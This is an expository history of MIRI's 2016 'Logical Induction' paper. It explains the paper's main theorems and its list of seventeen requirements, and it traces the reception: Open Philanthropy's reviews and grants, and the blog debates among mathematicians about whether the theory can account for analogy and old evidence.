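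To learn from observed bits, the reasoner needs conditional probabilities, which she calculates by dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ. Early on, this ratio can exceed 100%. For example, if she gives "φ and ψ" 12% and ψ only 1%, the result is 1,200%. The paper caps the ratio at 100% and proves that the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom, so all the other theorems apply to them too.

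Non-dogmatism limits how confident a logical inductor can become that arithmetic is free of contradictions. Suppose Peano arithmetic is consistent, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. Then "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" is a theorem for each n, since one could in principle check all the proofs up to that length. By provability induction, its probability on day n approaches 1. But "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is a claim about proofs of every length. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms do not prove it, so non-dogmatism keeps its probability below 1 even in the limit.

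A program that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would also pass the first half of this test. But if a fast program lists only inconsistent theories, the probability a logical inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

### Beliefs about its own beliefs

A logical inductor also has to assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. It learns in a timely manner to give high probability to true statements about its current probabilities and low probability to false ones, except when a probability is very close to the boundary the statement mentions.

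Excluding discontinuous traders lets a logical inductor cope with paradoxes. For each n, let χₙ be the sentence "on day n, my probability is below 80%". Discontinuous traders could exploit any market's price for a similar sentence. Continuous traders buy χₙ when its price is clearly below 80 cents and sell when it is clearly above, so its probability, Pₙ(χₙ), approaches 80%. It gets so close that no efficient trader can predict which side of 80% it will fall on, and to any such trader χₙ looks about 80% likely to be true. For the 50% version of the sentence, MIRI's announcement describes the probabilities as oscillating pseudorandomly around 50%.

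Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the inductor's probability for φₙ on day n approaches its expectation, on that same day, of the probability it will assign on any later day f(n). It therefore does not expect its probability to move in a particular direction. As they point out in the abridged version, this property is much weaker than trust in its future probabilities. A reasoner could give φ 50% and be sure that by tomorrow she will have worked out the answer but will react insanely, giving φ probability 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. Her expected future probability would be exactly 50%, but she would have good reason to disregard her future opinion.

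Real trust would mean that, on learning she will later give φ more than 95%, she gives it at least 95% now. Formal logic cannot offer the corresponding guarantee. If a sufficiently strong system proved "whatever I prove is true", even just for contradictions, Gödel's second theorem would make it inconsistent. The inductor's version replaces proof with high probability. Let I be a quantity that is 0 if the later probability of φ is at most p, and that rises steadily to 1 as the later probability goes from p to p + δ. Count φ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then, with an error that vanishes as n grows,

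expected value today of (φ × I) ≥ p × expected value today of I.

Dividing both sides by the expected value of I gives roughly the guarantee we wanted.

I has to rise gradually because of sentences like "tomorrow my probability for this sentence will be below 50%". Given that tomorrow's probability will be 50% or more, the sentence must be false, so today's probability should be close to 0. The simple rule would wrongly require at least 50%. Given only that tomorrow's probability will be extremely close to 50%, the inductor assigns the sentence about 50%. So the inductor trusts its future probabilities, but it can still improve on them for a paradoxical sentence when given their exact values.

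### How long the reasoner may have to wait

None of these theorems says when an inductor will have learned a pattern. For single sentences, the paper proves that no useful general answer exists. Suppose there were a computable function f such that, for every theorem φ and every ε > 0, the inductor's probability for φ stayed above 1 − ε on all days after day f(φ, ε). We could then decide whether any given sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

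- The first looks for a proof of φ.
- The second looks for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the probability of φ is 1 − 1/b or less.

If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and, by the definition of f, the second never does. If φ is not a theorem, the first search never succeeds, but by non-dogmatism the limiting probability of φ is below 1. For some large enough b, the probability then stays below 1 − 1/b from some day onwards, so the second search succeeds. If f were computable, a program could therefore run both searches and decide whether any given φ is a theorem. No program can do this for a theory that can describe computations, so f is not computable. This holds for every logical inductor for such a theory, not only LIA.

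The criterion also doesn't constrain the probabilities on any particular day. If we set all of a logical inductor's probabilities to 0 on day 23, or replace those of its first trillion days with random numbers, it is still a logical inductor. Changing finitely many days alters a trader's total winnings by a limited amount, which cannot turn an unlimited gain into a limited one. If a trader's later orders depended on the old prices, those prices can be written into its program as constants. So nobody could tell from a finite record of prices, however long or absurd, whether it came from a logical inductor.

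The paper does not give a running time for LIA. The time depends on the order in which LIA lists the traders and the candidate prices, and the paper specifies neither order. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the runtime as "abysmal". They expect a trade-off between the computing time an inductor uses each day and the number of days it needs, but they do not work out that trade-off.

### Seventeen requirements

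"Logical Induction" opens with a list of 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues report that logical inductors have the first twelve: computability, coherence in the limit, approximate coherence before then, learning of statistical patterns, calibration, non-dogmatism about sentences, non-dogmatism about whole theories, dominance over the universal semimeasure, conditional probabilities, knowledge of one's own beliefs, self-trust and resistance to exploitation. They designed the algorithm only for computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten properties followed.

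Garrabrant and colleagues concede "ample room to disagree" about requirements that a logical inductor meets only asymptotically. One example is non-dogmatism, which requires that a reasoner not be certain of a mathematical claim without proof. A logical inductor can be certain of an unproved falsehood on a given day, and the theorem guarantees only that it will not remain certain forever.

Requirement 13, which comes from Gaifman, is that a reasoner should be able to confirm universal laws. "Logical Induction" gives this up to meet requirements 1 and 2. The consistency of arithmetic, if it holds, is one such law, and an inductor never becomes certain of it.

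Requirement 14 is practical efficiency, which LIA lacks. The paper suggests choosing a narrow subject and a small set of very fast traders, then finding approximately stable prices with standard optimisation methods. Whether the result would reason well is an empirical question that the paper does not test. Requirement 15 is the ability to direct one's thinking. LIA has no mechanism for deciding what to think about next, so someone who wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, cannot tell LIA to concentrate on it.

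"Logical Induction" calls the last two cases unclear. Requirement 16 is to give sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical claim were true. In 1993, a mathematician could have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Once the theorem is proved, logic allows any answer, because everything follows from a contradiction. An inductor might answer sensibly while the proof is still far off, since some of its plausible worlds make the theorem false. But the probability of those worlds goes to 0, and the paper doesn't guarantee that the conditional probabilities are reasonable along the way. This matters for a program that chooses between actions by predicting what would happen if it gave each possible output, because all but one of those suppositions are false.

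Requirement 17 is to let old evidence support a new theory. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's equations, and when Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy, they rightly counted this in the theory's favour. An ideal Bayesian has no old evidence left to count, because she has already considered every hypothesis and used every observation. A logical inductor keeps finding new patterns in old data, in a weak sense, as more traders join the market. But it finds them by going through every possible trader in turn, which explains little about how a scientist comes up with a good theory.

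## Claims, reactions and later work from 2016 to 2026

Garrabrant and colleagues did not expect anyone to run LIA, which they describe in their introduction as a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of how to manage logical uncertainty. They hoped it would be useful in the way that Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor has been.

### What MIRI hoped for

The comparison with Solomonoff rests partly on how little information LIA needs. Suppose we number the basic sentences of arithmetic and connect LIA to a theorem prover. LIA then receives only lists such as "number 92,305 or number 19,666 is true; number 8,517 is false", without being told what the numbers stand for. From these lists it eventually develops accurate beliefs about arithmetic, much as Solomonoff's predictor works out its environment from a string of 0s and 1s.

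Solomonoff's predictor weighs many hypotheses, favouring those that are simple and predict well. Machine learning researchers use a similar recipe on a small scale in *ensemble methods*, which combine the forecasts of several models and often do better than any one of them. Garrabrant and colleagues thought that a version of this recipe for logical questions, with traders in place of forecasters, would be one of the key applications of their work. In MIRI's announcement, Soares writes that Solomonoff's theory "gave rise to" ensemble methods. In the paper, he and his co-authors claim only that ensemble methods share the theory's basic recipe, which is a weaker reason to expect logical induction to produce useful methods too.

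The paper also suggests that logical inductors could already serve as a "drop-in replacement" for the perfect reasoners of economics and game theory, who know every consequence of their beliefs. Soares gives an example from value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. An AI system tries to learn a woman's preferences by watching her play chess, and she makes a move that loses the game. If the system models her as a perfect reasoner, it may conclude that she wanted to lose. Soares thought logical induction might help to supply a better model, one that allows that she wanted to win but had not worked out where the move led.

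"Drop-in" is too strong here, because players in game theory choose actions and a logical inductor only assigns probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues say that LIA is not a decision-making algorithm. The criterion also permits any probabilities on a given day, so we cannot use it to predict which mistakes a chess player is likely to make on a particular move.

Garrabrant and colleagues hoped their work would benefit AI safety indirectly. Like Soares and Fallenstein, who used Shannon's ideal chess as an example, they thought engineers would find it easier to make a system's shortcuts reliable if they could relate those shortcuts to an ideal algorithm. Their precedent was Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes, a 2013 machine learning method that researchers can understand as an approximation to Bayesian inference. In his part of the group's slides, Critch adds that, without source code to examine,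 people tend to think of future AI systems simply as "good at stuff".

Soares was more expansive in the announcement. He saw a good chance that the framework would open up questions in metamathematics, decision theory and game theory that had "long seemed intractable", although he was only "cautiously optimistic" about decision theory and value alignment. He also thought the theorems supported a common intuition among computer scientists. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt, yet this rarely gets in the way of reasoning about programs in practice. A logical inductor behaves similarly:

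- If a fast program lists programs that all halt, the inductor learns to expect each new one to halt.
- If the listed programs provably run forever, it learns to expect that.
- If they run forever but nobody can prove it, it learns not to expect them to halt any time soon, even though it can't tell whether they ever will.

In a fundraising post that autumn, MIRI connected the result to a much larger goal of developing "a fully naturalized AIXI by 2020". AIXI is Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which uses Solomonoff's predictor to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. A naturalized version would be part of the world it reasons about and have limited computing power. MIRI called logical induction a promising step towards this, but was unsure how far it could lead.

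### A review before publication

Open Philanthropy looked at the result before MIRI released the paper. It was deciding how much money to give MIRI in 2016, and MIRI sent it five pieces of recent work that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. Two were "Inductive Coherence" and the paper on unbounded delays, the two halves that Garrabrant had since combined. Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and two outside reviewers assessed each of these two papers. The fifth piece was logical induction itself, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. MIRI presented it in person to its only two reviewers, Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI risk programme, and Paul Christiano, one of the advisers.

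The reviewers found the work overall "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers' discussion suggested that an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce a similar amount in one to three years. The advisers also largely agreed that this line of research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time to discuss the work enough with its researchers. This makes the poor reviews hard to interpret, but also means MIRI could offer outsiders little evidence of progress. MIRI considered logical induction more impressive than its older work, and Open Philanthropy reserved judgement until it could examine a written version. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a larger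 grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave the money partly because so few people were clearly qualified to assess the research that its own assessment might be wrong.

### The first readers

In early September 2016, a reader of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog asked what it means to say that an unproved conjecture is "probably" true. The discussion in Aaronson's *Open Thread* (2016) produced a good test case. One reader felt that the many cases mathematicians had computed strongly supported the Riemann hypothesis. The Collatz conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Computers had confirmed this for starting numbers up to about 2^60, but two readers doubted that this counted for much.

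A full theory of logical uncertainty should explain this difference. The theorems about logical inductors do not explain it, because they do not determine how much a given number of confirmed cases should raise the probability of a general law. If the law cannot be refuted, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting probability above 0, but that applies equally to both conjectures.

A mathematician commenting as Sniffnoy had written in the thread that nobody had yet made sense of such probabilities. Ten days later, after reading the summary of the new paper, Sniffnoy thought MIRI might have found "the first sensible notion" of them. The introduction gave Sniffnoy a doubt, because logical inductors fail requirement 13, the ability to confirm universal laws. Another reader pointed to Sawin and Demski's proof that a computable method with this ability must come to disbelieve other true statements. Sniffnoy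 concluded that the requirement was probably not worth having. Aaronson, whom Garrabrant and colleagues thank for comments on their work, did not join this exchange.

Yuan wrote a longer account on 19 September for the *n-Category Café*, a group blog about mathematics. He was excited by the paper and wanted more mathematicians to look at it. He speculated that it might clarify the informal probability arguments mathematicians make about hard conjectures, such as Boklan and Conway's argument that there are no Fermat primes beyond those already known.

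Fermat numbers have the form 2^(2^n) + 1, and the five known Fermat primes are those for n = 0 to 4. A simple version of the argument estimates the chance that a large number N is prime as 1/ln N. This is about 4.5% for n = 5 and roughly halves with each step, so the chances for all the Fermat numbers from n = 5 onward add up to about 9%. Like the 10% for a digit of π, this figure has no meaning in ordinary probability theory.

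### Can an inductor recognise an analogy?

The sharpest objection came from David Corfield, a philosopher who had written about degrees of belief in mathematics, in the comments under Yuan's post. He wanted to know what gives a mathematician a reasoned belief in a particular conjecture. He thought this was one of the most interesting parts of the subject, and he expected very little from the paper on it.

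His own answer emphasised analogy. The mathematician George Pólya had proposed the rule that if A is analogous to B, and A turns out to be true, then B becomes more likely. Corfield's example was Leonhard Euler's calculation of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, the sum of the reciprocals of the squares. The function sin x / x is 0 at x = ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. If it were a polynomial with those roots, it would factor as

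sin x / x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

Euler factored sin x / x by its roots, as (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…, even though it is not a polynomial. Multiplying out this product gives an x² coefficient of −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/π². The usual series for sin x / x begins 1 − x²/6, so the same coefficient must be −1/6, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is therefore π²/6. The Weierstrass factorization theorem justified this step only much later. Corfield asked what about the resemblance to polynomials had made Euler trust the factorization.

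Another mathematician, Mike Shulman, asked whether a logical inductor could detect analogies. Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that in one sense it could. Suppose a fast program lists hard-to-decide sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … about one kind of object and ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃, … about another, and φₙ and ψₙ are usually either both true or both false. The inductor's probabilities for φₙ and ψₙ on day n will move close together as n grows, except where a difference between them makes its predictions more accurate. Shulman found this interesting but doubted that many real analogies could be written as two matched lists, and Benson-Tilsen agreed.

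Benson-Tilsen then offered a more general argument. If human mathematicians have a mental procedure for guessing accurately before they have a proof, a polynomial-time program could presumably carry it out and trade on the guesses. The inductor would have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians, since otherwise the program would exploit it.

This does not answer Corfield. It implies that an inductor would eventually match Euler's judgement over a long series of such guesses, but it does not explain how Euler reached any of them. Euler was also considering a single function, and the criterion guarantees nothing about a single sentence before it is proved. Yuan replied that how people use analogies is probably a question for cognitive science. He saw the paper as part of a different project, which is to work out how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power ought to reason.

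Corfield and Yuan agreed more closely about old evidence, the subject of requirement 17. Suppose you have derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure it is right. A friend points out that with the height set to zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. You already knew the area of a ring, but not that your formula would produce it. If you had given a 10% chance to the formula being wrong and still passing this test, your confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. That the formula passes the test is a logical fact, so a logical inductor can be unsure of it at first and learn from it later.

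Two well-known mathematicians joined in without assessing the paper. Terence Tao mentioned a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak for a Bayesian form of complexity theory, which did not yet have much of a rigorous framework. John Baez recommended economists' work on *bounded rationality*, which takes into account that reasoning takes time and effort. Soares replied that he was "pretty hopeful" that logical induction would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality, and listed some problems such a theory would have to solve.

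One of these problems involves two copies of the same program playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the program outputs "defect". We would like to say that it would have done better by cooperating, because its copy would then have cooperated too, but this supposes something false about the program's output. Requirement 16 covers this situation, but the paper had left it open, so any progress on decision theory still depended on work that nobody had done.

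### Follow-up work and a larger grant

On 21 September, Garrabrant and colleagues also posted the paper to the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, a collection of reports in theoretical computer science. MIRI said that autumn it was submitting the work to journals. The abridged version became a conference paper in 2017.

MIRI's researchers and their collaborators discussed early extensions on an online forum. In its October newsletter, MIRI (2016) listed four posts, including *Logical Inductors That Trust Their Limits* and *The Set of Logical Inductors Is Not Convex*. The second title means that averaging the prices of two logical inductors may not produce a logical inductor. This is a surprising weakness in a standard of good reasoning, since averaging is a common way to combine two experts' opinions.

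One commenter on MIRI's fundraising post welcomed the "buzz around logical induction" but noted that the bloggers were former MIRI staff or already in its sphere of influence. The commenter added that an earlier MIRI result in decision theory, also promoted as a breakthrough, had so far been disappointing. After Open Philanthropy's harsh reviews, the commenter wanted more evidence from independent experts, and bet $1,000 at even odds that the funder's next assessment of MIRI's research would not be more favourable.

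The commenter lost when Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years in 2017. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) attributes the grant largely to two factors. Open Philanthropy had by then made several other grants in AI safety, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. It had also received a "very positive review" of logical induction from a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

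The review is the strongest outside endorsement in this early record, but it is difficult to weigh because Open Philanthropy described the reviewer's standing without giving their name or arguments. Open Philanthropy also said it would not usually make a grant of this size on the strength of one such review. Its advisers' views, taken together, still left it sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable, though it had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, given how different it was from other work on AI safety.
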